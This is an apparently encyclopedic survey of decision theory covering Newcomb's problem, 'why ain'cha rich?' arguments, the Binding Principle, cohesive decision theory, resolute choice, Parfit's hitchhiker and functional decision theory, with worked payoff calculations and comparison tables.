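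Evidentialists can reply that everyone in Newcomb's problem faces the same choice, because everyone has the same evidence when choosing. One-boxers do better if we compare everyone who has the same evidence, but two-boxers do better by exactly $1,000 if we compare only people whose opaque boxes have the same contents. Schwarz admits that he has no neutral reason for preferring the second comparison, and he thinks evidentialists have none for preferring the first. He concludes that "why ain'cha rich?" arguments always beg the question.

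*Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* draws on the literature on moral responsibility to challenge the claim that two-boxers who end up poor had no opportunity to get more. In a Frankfurt case, a man does something of his own accord while a bystander waits, ready to make him do it if he shows any sign of wavering. Many philosophers think the bystander deprives him of the opportunity to do otherwise. The paper argues that anyone who accepts this cannot consistently defend two-boxers by saying that they had no opportunity to get more. The objection does not apply to a causalist who rejects this view of Frankfurt cases.

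Another causalist reply accepts that wealth is relevant to rationality. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents a debate in which a two-boxer called Chloe comes to hold that the sign of a rational agent is the wealth she creates in the long run, not the wealth she has. An agent who takes both boxes adds a thousand dollars to what she would otherwise have had, and if she also finds a million, the predictor put it there.

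Schwarz doubts that it would be profitable to become a one-boxer in advance in case you face Newcomb's problem, because of a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same, but a demon has put a million dollars in the opaque one only if she worked out that you would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone should take both boxes here. People with a two-boxing disposition then leave with $1,001,000, while people who have bound themselves to one-boxing in the original problem leave with $1,000. Which disposition is more profitable depends on which of the two cases you are more likely to face.

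A reader of Schwarz's post objected that Newcomb's problem is much closer to ordinary life, since people often give power or help to those they judge trustworthy and hardly ever reward untrustworthiness. Schwarz replied that such problems might be common if people cared only about things like money, but real people also care about integrity, their reputation and each other, which gives them ordinary reasons to cooperate. The reader may be right about how often the cases occur, but then the advantage of one-boxers depends on whom they deal with, and it would disappear among Schwarz's demons.

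### Betting on the Yankees

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, followers of EDT and CDT both tend to end up with a thousand dollars, so an evidentialist who boasts of her wealth is open to the same taunt there. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, looked for something worse for EDT. He argues that a rational person should never be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions, and that evidentialists sometimes can. The best-known case from this work concerns ten baseball games between the New York Yankees and the Boston Red Sox. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each game, and before each one you must take one of two bets:

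| | The Yankees win | The Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| You bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| You bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

If you know nothing more, a bet on the Yankees is worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70, and a bet on the Red Sox is worth −$0.70. EDT and CDT both recommend the Yankees. But before you place each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it. Some people cannot take part, as in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Suppose someone would bet on the Red Sox if told she will win, and on the Yankees if told she will lose. Then if the Yankees are going to win, either prediction would be false.

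If the predictor tells an evidentialist that she will win her bet, she prefers winning $2 on the Red Sox to winning $1 on the Yankees. If it tells her that she will lose, she prefers losing $1 on the Red Sox to losing $2 on the Yankees. She therefore bets on the Red Sox every time. Over ten games she can expect to win once and lose nine times, for a net loss of $7. In Meacham's version, a causalist ignores the predictor because the announcement has no effect on the game. He bets on the Yankees every time and can expect a net gain of $7.

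The causalist's position is less secure than this suggests, because it depends on how likely he thinks he is to back the Yankees. If he begins by thinking himself equally likely to make either bet, the announcement leaves him 90% confident of a Yankees win. But if he hears that he will lose and is sure that he will back the Yankees, he must conclude that the Red Sox will win, and CDT recommends backing them. With these prizes, the Yankees look better after bad news only while his credence that he will back them is below 9/11, or about 82%. He is in a position like Tereza's in Death in Damascus. To keep to the Yankees, he must set aside his own leanings, as Joyce allows a deliberating agent to do.

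Evidentialists reject Arntzenius's conclusion on other grounds. *Arntzenius on ‘Why ain’cha rich?’* (2012), by Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, makes two objections. One is that the example is subtly incoherent. The 2011 preprint of the article draws the reasons for this from Michael Dummett's work on when one can coherently believe in backward causation. The difficulty may be that someone who has heard that she will win seems free to take either bet, and whichever she takes will be the winning one, yet her bet is supposed to have no influence on who wins.

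The other objection is that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts. Among people who have heard that they will win, those who back the Red Sox get a dollar more than those who back the Yankees, and the same is true among people who have heard that they will lose. The evidentialist does badly over the series only because she hears bad news before nine games out of ten. Schwarz reports a similar answer from Ahmed's later work, where the returns that matter are those an agent can foresee from the evidence she has when she chooses. Schwarz replies that judging a decision rule by such returns already assumes EDT. He concedes that the same objection could be made to his own preference for holding the contents of the boxes fixed.

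### Choosing with news from the future

The predictor's announcements are an example of foreknowledge, which Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* defines as knowledge that is about the future and is caused by future events. Gallow argues that foreknowledge creates no new problems for CDT. In one of his examples, Santa has left a gift for you and a gift for your sister. One contains the year's most popular toy and the other a lump of coal. You have a decorative sticker to put on one of the gifts, and where you put it doesn't affect who opens which gift. A reliable oracle tells you that the gift you put it on will turn out to contain the toy.

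If you want the toy, EDT recommends putting the sticker on your own gift. A causal rule proposed by Christopher Hitchcock gives the same advice. Under it, you first work out what each act would bring about, using the credences you would have without the oracle's news, and only then take the news into account. Gallow prefers ordinary CDT, which gives you no reason to prefer either gift, since the sticker cannot move the toy.

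He supports this by imagining an onlooker who knows more. Suppose your sister has the sticker, values the toy at $100, and would have to pay $90 to put the sticker on her own gift. You have looked inside your gift and know who has the toy. Whatever you saw, you would think she was wasting her money, because paying the $90 wouldn't change what is inside. He suggests that people are tempted to pay because they confuse control over what they have reason to believe with control over what is true.

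The same test applies to the evidentialist at the baseball game. In nine games out of ten, an onlooker who knew the Yankees were going to win would see her exchange a gain of $1 for a loss of $1. An evidentialist will answer that she has to choose on her own evidence, not the onlooker's. Gallow's onlooker plays the same role as the friend who has seen inside the opaque box, and the two arguments will probably persuade the same people.

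Foreknowledge does cause trouble for some ways of calculating causal expected utility. Suppose a bet on a fair coin costs $50 and pays $150 if the coin lands heads, and the oracle says it will land tails. If you weigh the outcomes by their chances, the bet is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25, so you take it even though you know you will lose. Gallow avoids this by holding fixed everything your choice does not influence, including how the coin will land. The bet is then worth −$50, so you refuse it.

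### Whom the Binding Principle would excuse

Evidentialists can use the Binding Principle to answer Arntzenius, and this answer does not depend on which bets we average over. Before the predictor speaks, an evidentialist who can bind herself commits to backing the Yankees, which is worth 70 cents a game to her, and she ends up as rich as the causalist. Only evidentialists who cannot bind themselves lose money on the Red Sox, so by the principle their losses do not count against EDT. The same reasoning excuses EDT in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem.

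The inability to bind oneself does not excuse CDT when the forecast predates the agent's birth, because a causalist then tends to end up poor even if she can bind herself. Meacham concludes that someone who accepts the Binding Principle should think that "why ain'cha rich?" favours EDT. This conclusion depends on how early the forecast is made. If the predictor makes it at noon and the causalist knew about it at eleven, binding herself then would have been early enough to affect the forecast, so she can plead that she was unable to do so, just as the evidentialist does.

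In Meacham's view, the case of an evidentialist who has always known what is in the boxes does not show that evidential decision theory faces the same problem as causal decision theory, because she never expects one-boxing to make her richer. A critic could use objective chances instead of the agent's own expectations. If the prediction has a 99.9% chance of being right, a committed one-boxer has a higher expected payoff, calculated from the chances, than this evidentialist.

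Meacham replies that if the agent does not know the chances, the argument just exploits her ignorance. If she does know them, her initial credences about the boxes do not match them. Philosophers generally accept the Principal Principle, which requires credences to match known chances, and it is unsurprising that an agent who violates it does badly. This reply seems right about an agent who is simply born with a conviction about the boxes. It less clearly applies to someone whose conviction comes from a reliable source, since Gallow's oracle can give a person good reason to be more confident of tails than the chance of tails would warrant.

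### Whether a theory recommends itself

We can also ask whether a decision theory would recommend following it. Brian Skyrms observed in 1982 that choosing a method for a whole series of decisions is itself a decision, so we can apply a decision rule to that choice. Meacham makes the test precise using comprehensive strategies. From an agent's credences and utilities, we can work out both how someone who follows the rule would act and which strategies the rule ranks highest. The rule is self-recommending for that agent if the strategies its followers would carry out are among those it ranks highest.

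No sensible rule passes for every agent. Suppose someone knows that a coin landed heads but that she will forget this before she can bet on it. Always betting on heads then looks better to her than following EDT, because she will be applying EDT with worse information. Similarly, a person who cares about everyone's happiness but expects to care only about money later would rather not let her later self choose. Neither case shows a flaw in EDT. Meacham therefore considers only agents who expect to update their credences in the standard way, keep the same desires, and follow the rule without lapses.

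EDT and CDT both still fail. With transparent boxes, EDT ranks the strategy of taking one box, whatever one sees, well above two-boxing, which is what its followers do. CDT ranks the strategy of taking only the first hundred pieces of Satan's apple far above taking them all. If the agents can bind themselves in time, both theories pass, because their followers can commit to the higher-ranked strategy. By the Binding Principle, then, neither failure matters.

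Passing the test is weaker evidence for a theory than it may appear, since a rule can pass and still do badly. CDT recommends itself to someone whose choice was predicted before she was born, because it ranks two-boxing $1,000 ahead of one-boxing, but she remains poor. A rule of always choosing the act with the lowest expected utility would also pass in many simple cases, since it ranks the worst strategies highest and its followers carry them out. Failing the test is more informative, because someone who trusts the theory then has reason, by the theory's own standards, to wish she acted differently.

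### Unstable decisions

The Binding Principle helps CDT most in the case of the walker in the desert. He would not lose his afternoon if he could bind himself, so the principle excuses CDT for that loss. It does not excuse the instability, which would remain even if he could bind himself. Someone who thinks Tereza's predicament is already a defect of CDT will still think so if she can bind herself.

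Gallow shows that news from the future can produce the same instability. You must toss either a black coin, which has a two-thirds chance of heads, or a white one, which has a two-thirds chance of tails. If you toss the black coin, you win $90 on heads and lose $90 on tails. If you toss the white one, you win and lose nothing. An oracle says that whichever coin you toss will land tails. If *c* is your credence that you will toss the black coin, tossing it has a causal expected utility of $30 − $120*c*. Tossing the black coin therefore looks worse than tossing the white one when *c* is above 25% and better when *c* is below 25%.

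EDT recommends the white coin. Gallow thinks CDT is right about how much each toss is worth. If you toss the white coin, the oracle's news was about that coin, so you have turned down a good bet on the black one. If you toss the black coin, you lose $90 that you could have kept. But he thinks it is a problem that CDT stops permitting a choice as soon as you expect to make it. Binding would help only if you could do it before the oracle spoke. You could then commit to the black coin, which is worth $30 on average, and both theories would recommend this over the white one.

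Andy Egan has argued that CDT clearly recommends the wrong act in some unstable decisions of this kind. Joyce replies in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* that Egan misapplies the theory by making agents commit themselves before they have taken in all the available information about what their acts would cause. If Joyce is right, these agents need time to finish deliberating, and being able to bind themselves early would not help them.

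### Mixed acts

Meacham rejects the Binding Principle, largely because it resembles an older defence of CDT. Some causalists noticed that unstable decisions tend to become stable if the agent can leave the choice to chance. Suppose Tereza can toss a coin to determine which city she goes to. This is a mixed act, a probability distribution over the ordinary acts available to her. A fair coin gives each city a probability of 50%, and other devices would give other probabilities.

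People seldom carry suitable chance devices, and it is hard to see how else they could perform mixed acts, so a causalist can't easily claim that such acts are always available. The causalist could instead restrict decision theory to agents who have mixed acts, but most of us want a theory that can advise people like ourselves. Meacham also considers a Mixed Acts Principle, which says that a counterintuitive result is no reason to reject a theory if it arises only for agents without mixed acts.

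Meacham objects that adding mixed acts changes the problem. In the original story, Tereza has two options and is almost certain to die. Mixed acts give her infinitely many options, and we must also assume that Death, who foresees her decisions, cannot foresee how her coin will land. She then has an even chance of surviving if she lets a fair coin choose her city. It would be good for her to have this option, but that does not show that CDT gives good advice to someone who lacks it. Omniscience would also be good to have, he notes, but we do not excuse a theory's bad results for people who lack it.

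He makes the same objection to the Binding Principle. Eve's original choice is between taking a piece of apple and refusing it. Adding a binding act for every strategy gives her a different decision, so the fact that she would have been all right if she could bind herself is irrelevant to whether she was well advised in the original one.

The analogy is imperfect, and the difference helps defenders of the principle. A mixed act can give Tereza an even chance of living, which neither of her ordinary acts can, whereas a binding act leads only to an outcome that some series of ordinary choices would also have reached. Eve, for example, was always physically able to take ten pieces and stop. Binding acts therefore change her situation less than a coin changes Tereza's, and are more naturally regarded as a tool she lacked than as a new problem.

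Eve's inability to bind herself and her theory produce the disaster together, and the comparison does not show which of them to blame. Defenders could also argue that she seems to have suffered because she lacked a binding act, since the harm disappears if we give her one and keep everything else the same. But the harm would also disappear if she remained unable to bind herself and followed a different rule, taking pieces only up to the tenth.

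Another reason Arntzenius and colleagues blame Eve's inability to bind herself is their view that nobody can reproach an agent whose every choice was rational. But if each of Eve's choices was rational, it was rational whether or not a binding act would have saved her, and the same defence covers a causalist whose choice was predicted before she was born. Anyone who accepts this argument can therefore do without the Binding Principle, and the argument won't reassure readers who doubt that Eve's choices were rational.

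### Capacities of an ideal agent

Schwarz is more favourable to both defences. He is sympathetic to the idea that an ideally rational agent needs a capacity for binding, and he has argued that she needs one for randomising. On this view, Eve and Tereza fall short of the ideal if they lack these capacities, and what happens to agents who fall short is no objection to a theory of ideal rationality. Decision theorists already idealise in a similar way when they ignore people's mistakes in arithmetic.

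This view, which Arntzenius and his co-authors do not share, would make the Binding Principle easier to defend, but it has two limits. The first is that being ideal does not guarantee that these acts will work. Tereza's coin saves her only if Death cannot predict it, which depends on Death. Ulysses needs a rope and a loyal crew. An agent cannot commit herself before a forecast that was made before she was born, however rational she is.

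The other limit is that if the theory describes only ideal agents, the rest of us still need to know what to do when we cannot bind ourselves. A person who cannot do long division needs a method she can use, even if an ideal reasoner would not need it. Schwarz's view may successfully defend CDT as an account of perfect rationality, but the walker in the desert would still have no better advice.

Meacham does accept a weaker excuse, based on the idea that "ought" implies "can". A decision rule is not at fault for a bad result that no rule could avoid without binding acts. This would excuse EDT and CDT if every possible rule led unbound agents to the same bad results, but some rules do not. Cohesive decision theory, for example, tells an unbound agent to act as she would have bound herself to act, so it permits Eve to stop after finitely many pieces. It has counterintuitive results of its own,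 and Meacham allows that some form of standard decision theory may still be the most plausible rule overall. Even so, he thinks Eve's expulsion and the walker's lost afternoon should count against the theories that lead to them.

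## Rules that tell unbound agents to act as if bound

If Eve's expulsion counts against EDT and CDT, we need to know whether a rule that spares her does better overall. Under cohesive decision theory, she works out which strategy she would have bound herself to at the outset, had she been able to, and makes the choice it assigns her now. She isn't actually bound to that strategy and need never have considered it before. Several philosophers give similar advice based on resolutions, plans or dispositions, but they disagree about whether the agent must have committed herself to anything beforehand.

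### Scoring whole strategies

Meacham builds the rule from comprehensive strategies, which he also uses to define binding. It has three steps:

1. The agent lists the comprehensive strategies.
2. She scores each one by the credences and utilities she had initially.
3. She looks up her present decision problem in the best strategy and performs the act it assigns there.

Let CS be the proposition that she acts in accordance with a given strategy, ic her initial credences and iu her initial utilities. The strategy's score, its cohesive expected utility, is

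CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(*w* : CS) × iu(*w*)

This is the ordinary formula for acts, except that a strategy replaces the act and initial attitudes replace current ones. Filling the placeholder with conditional credences gives an evidential version of the rule, and filling it with imaging gives a causal version.

The rule parts company with EDT when an agent can see into both of Newcomb's boxes. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, use a version in which the predictor supplies the million if and only if she predicts that the agent would take one box on seeing it. The strategies that matter differ in what the agent does when she sees the million and when she sees an empty box. With a 99% accurate predictor, their evidential scores are:

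| On seeing the million | On seeing an empty box | Initial expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | $10,010 |

Now suppose the agent looks and sees the million. The best strategy, shown in the top row, includes taking only one box in this problem, so she leaves the thousand behind. Under EDT, she would compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and take both boxes.

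The causal version gives the same advice only if following a strategy would influence the forecast. If the predictor made the forecast before the agent was born, no strategy of hers can influence it, so the causal version recommends taking both.

Many people will find it absurd to leave behind money they can see and are free to take, and Meacham lists this among the rule's counterintuitive results. A defender can reply that someone who would take the extra thousand would probably be looking at an empty box. But this reply concerns how well the agent could have expected to do before she looked, and she is choosing after looking.

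The result is harder to defend if the predictor is stingy, as Meacham assumes, and supplies the million only to agents she expects to take one box whatever they see. The strategy that was best before is then worth about $11,000, and the best strategy is now to take one box in either case. One time in a hundred, the predictor makes a mistake and an agent who follows this strategy sees an empty box. The rule then requires the agent to take only the empty box and leave the thousand dollars, so she gets nothing.

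### What the agent has learned since

An agent who uses her initial credences still takes into account what she has learned since, because her current credences are part of the decision problem she looks up in step three. If the best strategy is to carry an umbrella when rain is likely and leave it at home otherwise, this morning's forecast determines whether she carries it. But what she has learned doesn't affect how she ranks the strategies.

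In most decisions this makes no practical difference, since the strategy that looks best at the outset is to respond to each piece of news as EDT or CDT would. Her willingness to carry an umbrella, for example, has no bearing on the forecast. The methods recommend different acts when how she would respond to an observation affects, or is evidence about, whether she will make that observation, as when her willingness to leave the thousand dollars bears on whether she will see the million.

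Meacham reports that several people have objected that an agent should do what seems reasonable by her current credences, not her initial ones. He replies that if they take "reasonable" to mean maximising expected utility in the standard way, they are assuming that standard decision theory is correct. If they take it to mean following cohesive decision theory, an agent who follows that theory already does what is reasonable by her current credences. He thinks we should accept the rule to the extent that its advice is intuitively correct. This is a fair answer to the objection, but by that standard he cannot discount the rule's bad advice about the empty box.

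He offers three accounts of the initial credences. They might be the first credences the agent ever had, though it seems arbitrary to favour those over, say, her last. They might be the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence at all, which philosophers call ur-priors. Or they might be the initial credences of an ideal subject in her situation, as Dennis Whitcomb suggested to him.

The first two accounts differ on someone who has always known that the million is there. If we use her actual first credences, no strategy affects how likely she thinks the million is, so taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead. If we use her ur-priors, she has to rank the strategies without that knowledge, so she takes one box.

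### Strategies the agent will not keep

Meacham's second version of the rule uses the agent's current utilities, u, and allows her to be unsure what her initial credences were:

CoEU₂(CS) = Σ*ᵢ* cr(ic*ᵢ*) Σ*ⱼ* ic*ᵢ*(*wⱼ* : CS) × u(*wⱼ*)

Here cr(ic*ᵢ*) is her current credence that her initial credences were ic*ᵢ*. She scores the strategy once for each set of credences she might have started with, then averages the scores. If she thinks her initial credences are equally likely to give a strategy a score of 10 or 4, the strategy scores 7. Unlike the first version, this one depends only on her current credences, utilities and options. The restricted Binding Principle and the test of whether a theory recommends itself apply only to rules that depend only on these.

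The Ulysses case shows the drawback of switching to current utilities. Suppose that his utilities in port are also his initial ones. Under both versions, he leaves port untied, because the best strategy by those utilities is to sail untied past the sirens to Ithaca. Under the first version, he follows that strategy even after he hears the sirens' song. Under the second, he re-evaluates the strategies by his new utilities once he hears the song, and he stays on the island. He ends up where the naive Ulysses does, although he could have had himself tied to the mast.

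Both versions give bad advice to the drinker who is deciding whether to go to the bar. Both recommend going, because the best strategy is to go and stay sober. Meacham concedes that the rule recommends this even if she thinks she will probably start drinking.

If she followed the rule all evening, she would not drink, because the strategy of going to the bar also includes refusing whisky. She is harmed only if she follows the rule at home and abandons it at the bar. But this defence is much like the Binding Principle, which Meacham rejects, because it relies on how she would fare if she were someone who kept to the rule. A defender could restrict the rule to people who will keep to it, or have the drinker allow for the chance that she will not. The restricted rule would not apply to her, and allowing for lapses brings back the predictions of later acts that cohesive decision theory was meant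 to replace.

### Paying the driver

Derek Parfit's 1984 case of a stranded hitchhiker has become a standard test for such rules. The hitchhiker's car has broken down in the desert at midnight, and the only other driver is willing to take him home for a reward that he can pay only once he is there. He cannot lie convincingly. *Rationality and Success* (Greene 2013) explains that the case also requires that he care only about getting home and keeping his money, and that he have no way to bind himself.

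Greene sets the reward at $1,000 and the value of being rescued at $1,000,000. The driver has a 90% chance of picking up the hitchhiker if he would pay her once home, and a 10% chance if he would not. A hitchhiker who would pay can therefore expect 0.9 × $999,000 = $899,100, and one who would not can expect $100,000. But once he is home, he already knows that she picked him up, and paying would only lose him $1,000. EDT and CDT both recommend keeping the money, just as they recommend taking both boxes when Newcomb's boxes are transparent.

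Parfit thought the hitchhiker's problem was that the driver could detect his beliefs. Greene disagrees, since even a man who sincerely believes he will pay may change his mind on the way home. The driver cares about his beliefs only as evidence of what he will do.

David Gauthier discussed a similar case, adapted from Hume, in which two farmers' crops ripen a week apart. Each will do better if they harvest both fields together. But once the first farmer has been helped, he would only lose by helping in return, and a neighbour who knows he is disposed not to return the help will not offer it. In 1986 Gauthier proposed that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it later. Greene restates the proposal as a rule that an agent should perform an act now if the best plan for her to follow at some earlier time included it. The hitchhiker's best plan at the roadside was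 to pay the driver on arrival, so under this rule he should pay.

Greene's version does not require the agent to have promised anything or formed the plan. Meacham counts Gauthier among those who do require an earlier commitment, citing a later paper of Gauthier's on assurances and threats. That requirement would make no difference to the hitchhiker, who presumably gave the driver his word, but it matters to anyone who learns of the prediction only after it has been made.

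The restated rule is also incomplete, as Greene points out, because it does not specify which earlier time counts. Before the driver made up her mind, the best plan was to pay, but five minutes into the journey the best plan was to keep the money.

### Resolving and planning

In Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, introduced in 1990, the agent commits at a definite time. A resolute chooser who sees that a plan is best resolves to follow it and later acts on that resolve. If the hitchhiker resolves at the roadside to pay, he pays when he gets home. The agent therefore evaluates plans, and the rule applies only if he actually made the earlier commitment.

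To choose resolutely, an agent has to give up separability, which *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) defines as the requirement that a choice within one part of a decision tree depend only on facts about that part. Under separability, the hitchhiker at his door should choose as he would if he had woken up there with a thousand dollars and someone asking for it. Without separability, an agent can't find the best plan by working backwards from the last choice, as the sophisticated Ulysses does. The same paper interprets resolute choice as cooperation among the agent's successive selves.

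Such cooperation, if possible, costs less than binding. A CDT agent who expects to face Newcomb's boxes might pay hundreds of thousands of dollars for a contract that gives her a reason to take one box. A resolute chooser who is equally predictable could resolve to take one box without paying for a contract.

Critics reply that nobody can carry out such a resolution, because when the time comes a rational agent will choose as if she had never made it. In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou examines two kinds of argument that a rational agent can carry it out. One is that it may be rational not to reconsider. If the hitchhiker settled the question at the roadside, he can hand over the money at his door without asking again whether it is worth his while. The other is that we should evaluate ways of deliberating before we evaluate acts. A way of deliberating may benefit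 the hitchhiker overall even if it sometimes leads him to act against his present preferences, and it might then be rational for him to follow it even on those occasions.

The first argument is more plausible as psychology, but it doesn't help someone who has reopened the question to answer it. The second does, but it assumes that if a way of deliberating is good, every act it leads to is rational. Causal decision theorists reject this assumption. They grant that it is worth becoming a one-boxer before the forecast, but they still take both boxes afterwards.

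Michael Bratman's 1987 theory of plans also requires the agent to have actually done something, namely formed a plan. A plan is a settled intention that normally rules out inconsistent options, so the agent evaluates what to do within the plans she already has. Meacham groups Bratman with Gauthier and McClennen and notes that their rules have an advantage in Satan's apple, because they oblige Eve to stop at the tenth piece if she has planned beforehand to stop there.

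Cohesive decision theory permits her to stop but does not require it. No strategy in her case is best, so she may follow any that comes within a tiny margin of the upper limit. For every piece, there is an acceptable strategy on which she takes it and stops soon afterwards. She could therefore take each piece under a different acceptable strategy and still end up with the whole apple. Making an actual plan prevents this, because she chooses one of the strategies in advance.

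But these rules do not help an agent who has made no plan. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, she first hears of the predictor when the boxes are in front of her, so she has had no chance to make one. A resolute chooser therefore takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does. McClennen mentions in a note that one might instead ask what the agent would have resolved if she had considered the matter, but according to Greene he does not develop the idea.

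### How far back to go

Greene thinks the idea needs a date and that cohesive decision theory, with ur-priors as its initial credences, does not supply one. Suppose the driver made her prediction on 1 July 2013. An agent with no evidence does not know whether that day is still to come. Planning to pay can get him rescued if it is, but only loses him the reward if the day has passed.

Let *a* be his ur-prior probability that the driver has not yet made the prediction. If the driver predicts almost perfectly, planning to pay brings him *a* × $1,000,000 at a cost of $1,000, so he should plan to pay only if *a* is above 0.001. If *a* is one half, he should refuse any driver who wants more than $500,000. Whether he pays would then depend on where the date falls among all the dates on which he might have found himself, which has nothing to do with him or the driver.

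The objection applies only to the causal version of the rule, which is the version Greene thinks is worth having. In the evidential version, the hitchhiker's following a strategy of paying is good evidence that the driver takes him, whether or not she has already made her prediction.

Greene's own rule, inceptive maximization, has an agent do whatever the best plan at the beginning would have included. To show why the rule must look back that far, he adds a second predictor to a version of Newcomb's problem in which someone offers you $1,000. The first predictor gave you a billion dollars if she expected you to accept the offer. Later, the second gave you a million if he expected you to refuse. Before either prediction, the best plan was to accept, and people who accept do far better on average. A rule that looked back only as far as the second prediction would have you refuse, because refusing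 was the best plan between the two predictions.

Someone could always have made a prediction earlier, so Greene suggests that the relevant beginning is the beginning of everything, not of the agent's life. His rule then recommends taking one box even if the predictor made the forecast before the agent was born. He calculates expected utility causally, so he can still advise people to smoke if chance alone gives some of them a lesion that causes both smoking and cancer, because no plan, however early, would have affected who got the lesion.

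These results are attractive, but the rule now has little in common with binding. The hitchhiker could at least have wished for a binding act at the roadside, but nobody could have performed one at the beginning of the universe. It is hard to see why an agent should defer to a choice she could never have made.

### Causal plans from the present onwards

One can evaluate plans without looking back. Jack Spencer has argued that CDT violates the modest principle that an agent who expects to choose well should prefer a decision that guarantees her a sum of money to one that is certain to leave her with less. In 2022 Gerard Rothfus traced the violation in Spencer's example to causalists treating present and later acts differently. They evaluate the present act by what it would cause, but they predict a later act and count it as evidence.

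This is why Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer pays 20 cents on Monday to escape a purchase that looks profitable to him on Tuesday.

Rothfus's plan-based theory treats present and later acts alike by evaluating the whole remaining plan causally, using the agent's current credences. It needs no earlier commitment. Under this theory, the buyer would judge on Monday that declining to pay and then buying the better-looking box is worth at least 50 cents, so he would keep his 20 cents. He would still buy the box and lose 25 cents on average, leaving him more consistent than before but slightly poorer. With Newcomb's boxes already filled, every remaining plan that leaves the thousand behind is $1,000 worse than one that takes it, so the theory recommends taking both boxes. Rothfus also found that treating present and later acts alike is not always enough to satisfy Spencer's principle.

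In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz defends the ordinary asymmetry between present and later acts. He thinks an agent should treat her later acts like those of another agent, because she directly controls only what she does now. He also proves, on assumptions he considers fairly uncontroversial, that if a plan is causally best on the supposition that the agent follows it, the rest of the plan remains best on that supposition while she carries it out. An agent with such a plan does not need to bind herself. In Newcomb insurance, however, neither plan that ends in betting "wrong" is best on the supposition that the agent will follow it.

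Rothfus later argued in *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) that the charge of inconsistency over time extends beyond EDT and CDT. Under the assumptions about belief that support the charge against those two theories, every decision theory that satisfies two attractive postulates faces a similar charge.

### Intervening on an act or on a policy

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented in 2017, requires no earlier commitment either. The agent asks how she would like every instance of her decision procedure to behave. MacDermott and colleagues make the comparison with EDT and CDT precise using causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects.

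Their graph of Newcomb's problem contains the agent's decision rule as well as her act. The rule causes her act, and it also influences the forecast, because the predictor bases the forecast on how the agent makes decisions. The act and the forecast together determine the payoff. If *D* is the act, *R* the decision rule, *U* the payoff and Obs whatever the agent has observed, the theories evaluate:

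- EDT: the expected value of *U* given *D* = *d* and Obs
- CDT: the expected value of *U* given do(*D* = *d*) and Obs
- FDT: the expected value of *U* given do(*R* = *r*)

The word "do" marks an intervention, which sets a variable directly and cuts it off from its causes. An EDT agent who supposes that she takes one box infers that she has a one-boxing rule, and therefore that the predictor probably supplied the million. A CDT agent sets the act itself, which cuts the arrow from the rule to the act. She can then infer nothing about the rule or the forecast from the act, so she takes both boxes. An FDT agent sets the rule, which changes both her act and the forecast, so she takes one box.

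With transparent boxes, the graph needs another arrow, from the forecast to the act, because the agent now sees the result before she chooses. EDT and CDT condition on Obs, which is what she has seen. This fixes the forecast, so both recommend taking both boxes. FDT's formula has no Obs. The agent decides what to do on seeing the million without assuming that she has seen it, which decision theorists call being updateless. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that FDT's advice to take one box comes from its updatelessness and not from an unusual view of causation. A CDT agent who chose a policy in the same updateless way would also take one box.

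FDT's view of causation matters when an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of herself. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If intervening on the agent's rule changed only how her own program runs, her copy would be unaffected and she would defect. FDT instead treats the intervention as changing what that program does wherever it runs, so her copy changes with her and she cooperates. MacDermott and colleagues call this a logical intervention and expect such cases to arise mainly for AI systems, whose code other agents can duplicate or inspect.

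Meacham sketches a version of cohesive decision theory that also coordinates different agents. This version ranks global strategies, each of which assigns a comprehensive strategy to every possible agent. Each agent then does her part in the best global strategy.

FDT's defenders do not fully agree about what it includes. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the funder Open Philanthropy, Scott Garrabrant separates three questions:

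- whether an agent should identify with her algorithm or with her physical self
- whether she should suppose an option evidentially or causally
- whether she should use everything she has learned or go back to a prior

He considers the first question the heart of FDT. Abram Demski adds that an agent does not choose her whole algorithm, only her policy, which is what she does in response to each input. Demski thinks FDT need not be updateless, whereas Rob Bensinger, who published the exchange, says that it was intended to be in the original paper.

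Demski uses a case called counterfactual mugging to distinguish evaluating policies from being updateless. In the usual version, a predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. On heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the predictor expects that the agent would have paid on tails. Suppose the coin has landed tails. If the agent evaluates policies by what she now knows, a policy of paying is worth −$100. If she evaluates them as she would have before the toss, it is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so she hands over the money. An updateless agent must therefore decide how much of what she knows to set aside. Demski calls this "a basic problem" and asks "which prior?" Meacham similarly has to say which credences are the initial ones.

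The rules differ in what they require and in what they recommend to someone who first hears of the transparent boxes when she is already looking at the million:

| Rule | Earlier commitment needed? | What the agent evaluates | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesive (evidential) | No | A strategy for every decision | One box |
| Resolute choice | Yes | A plan | Both |
| Gauthier | Yes for Meacham, no for Greene | A disposition or plan | Depends on the earlier time |
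| Bratman | Yes | Acts, within existing plans | Both |
| Inceptive maximization | No | A plan, from the beginning | One box |
| Rothfus | No | A plan, from now on | Both |
| FDT (updateless) | No | A policy | One box |

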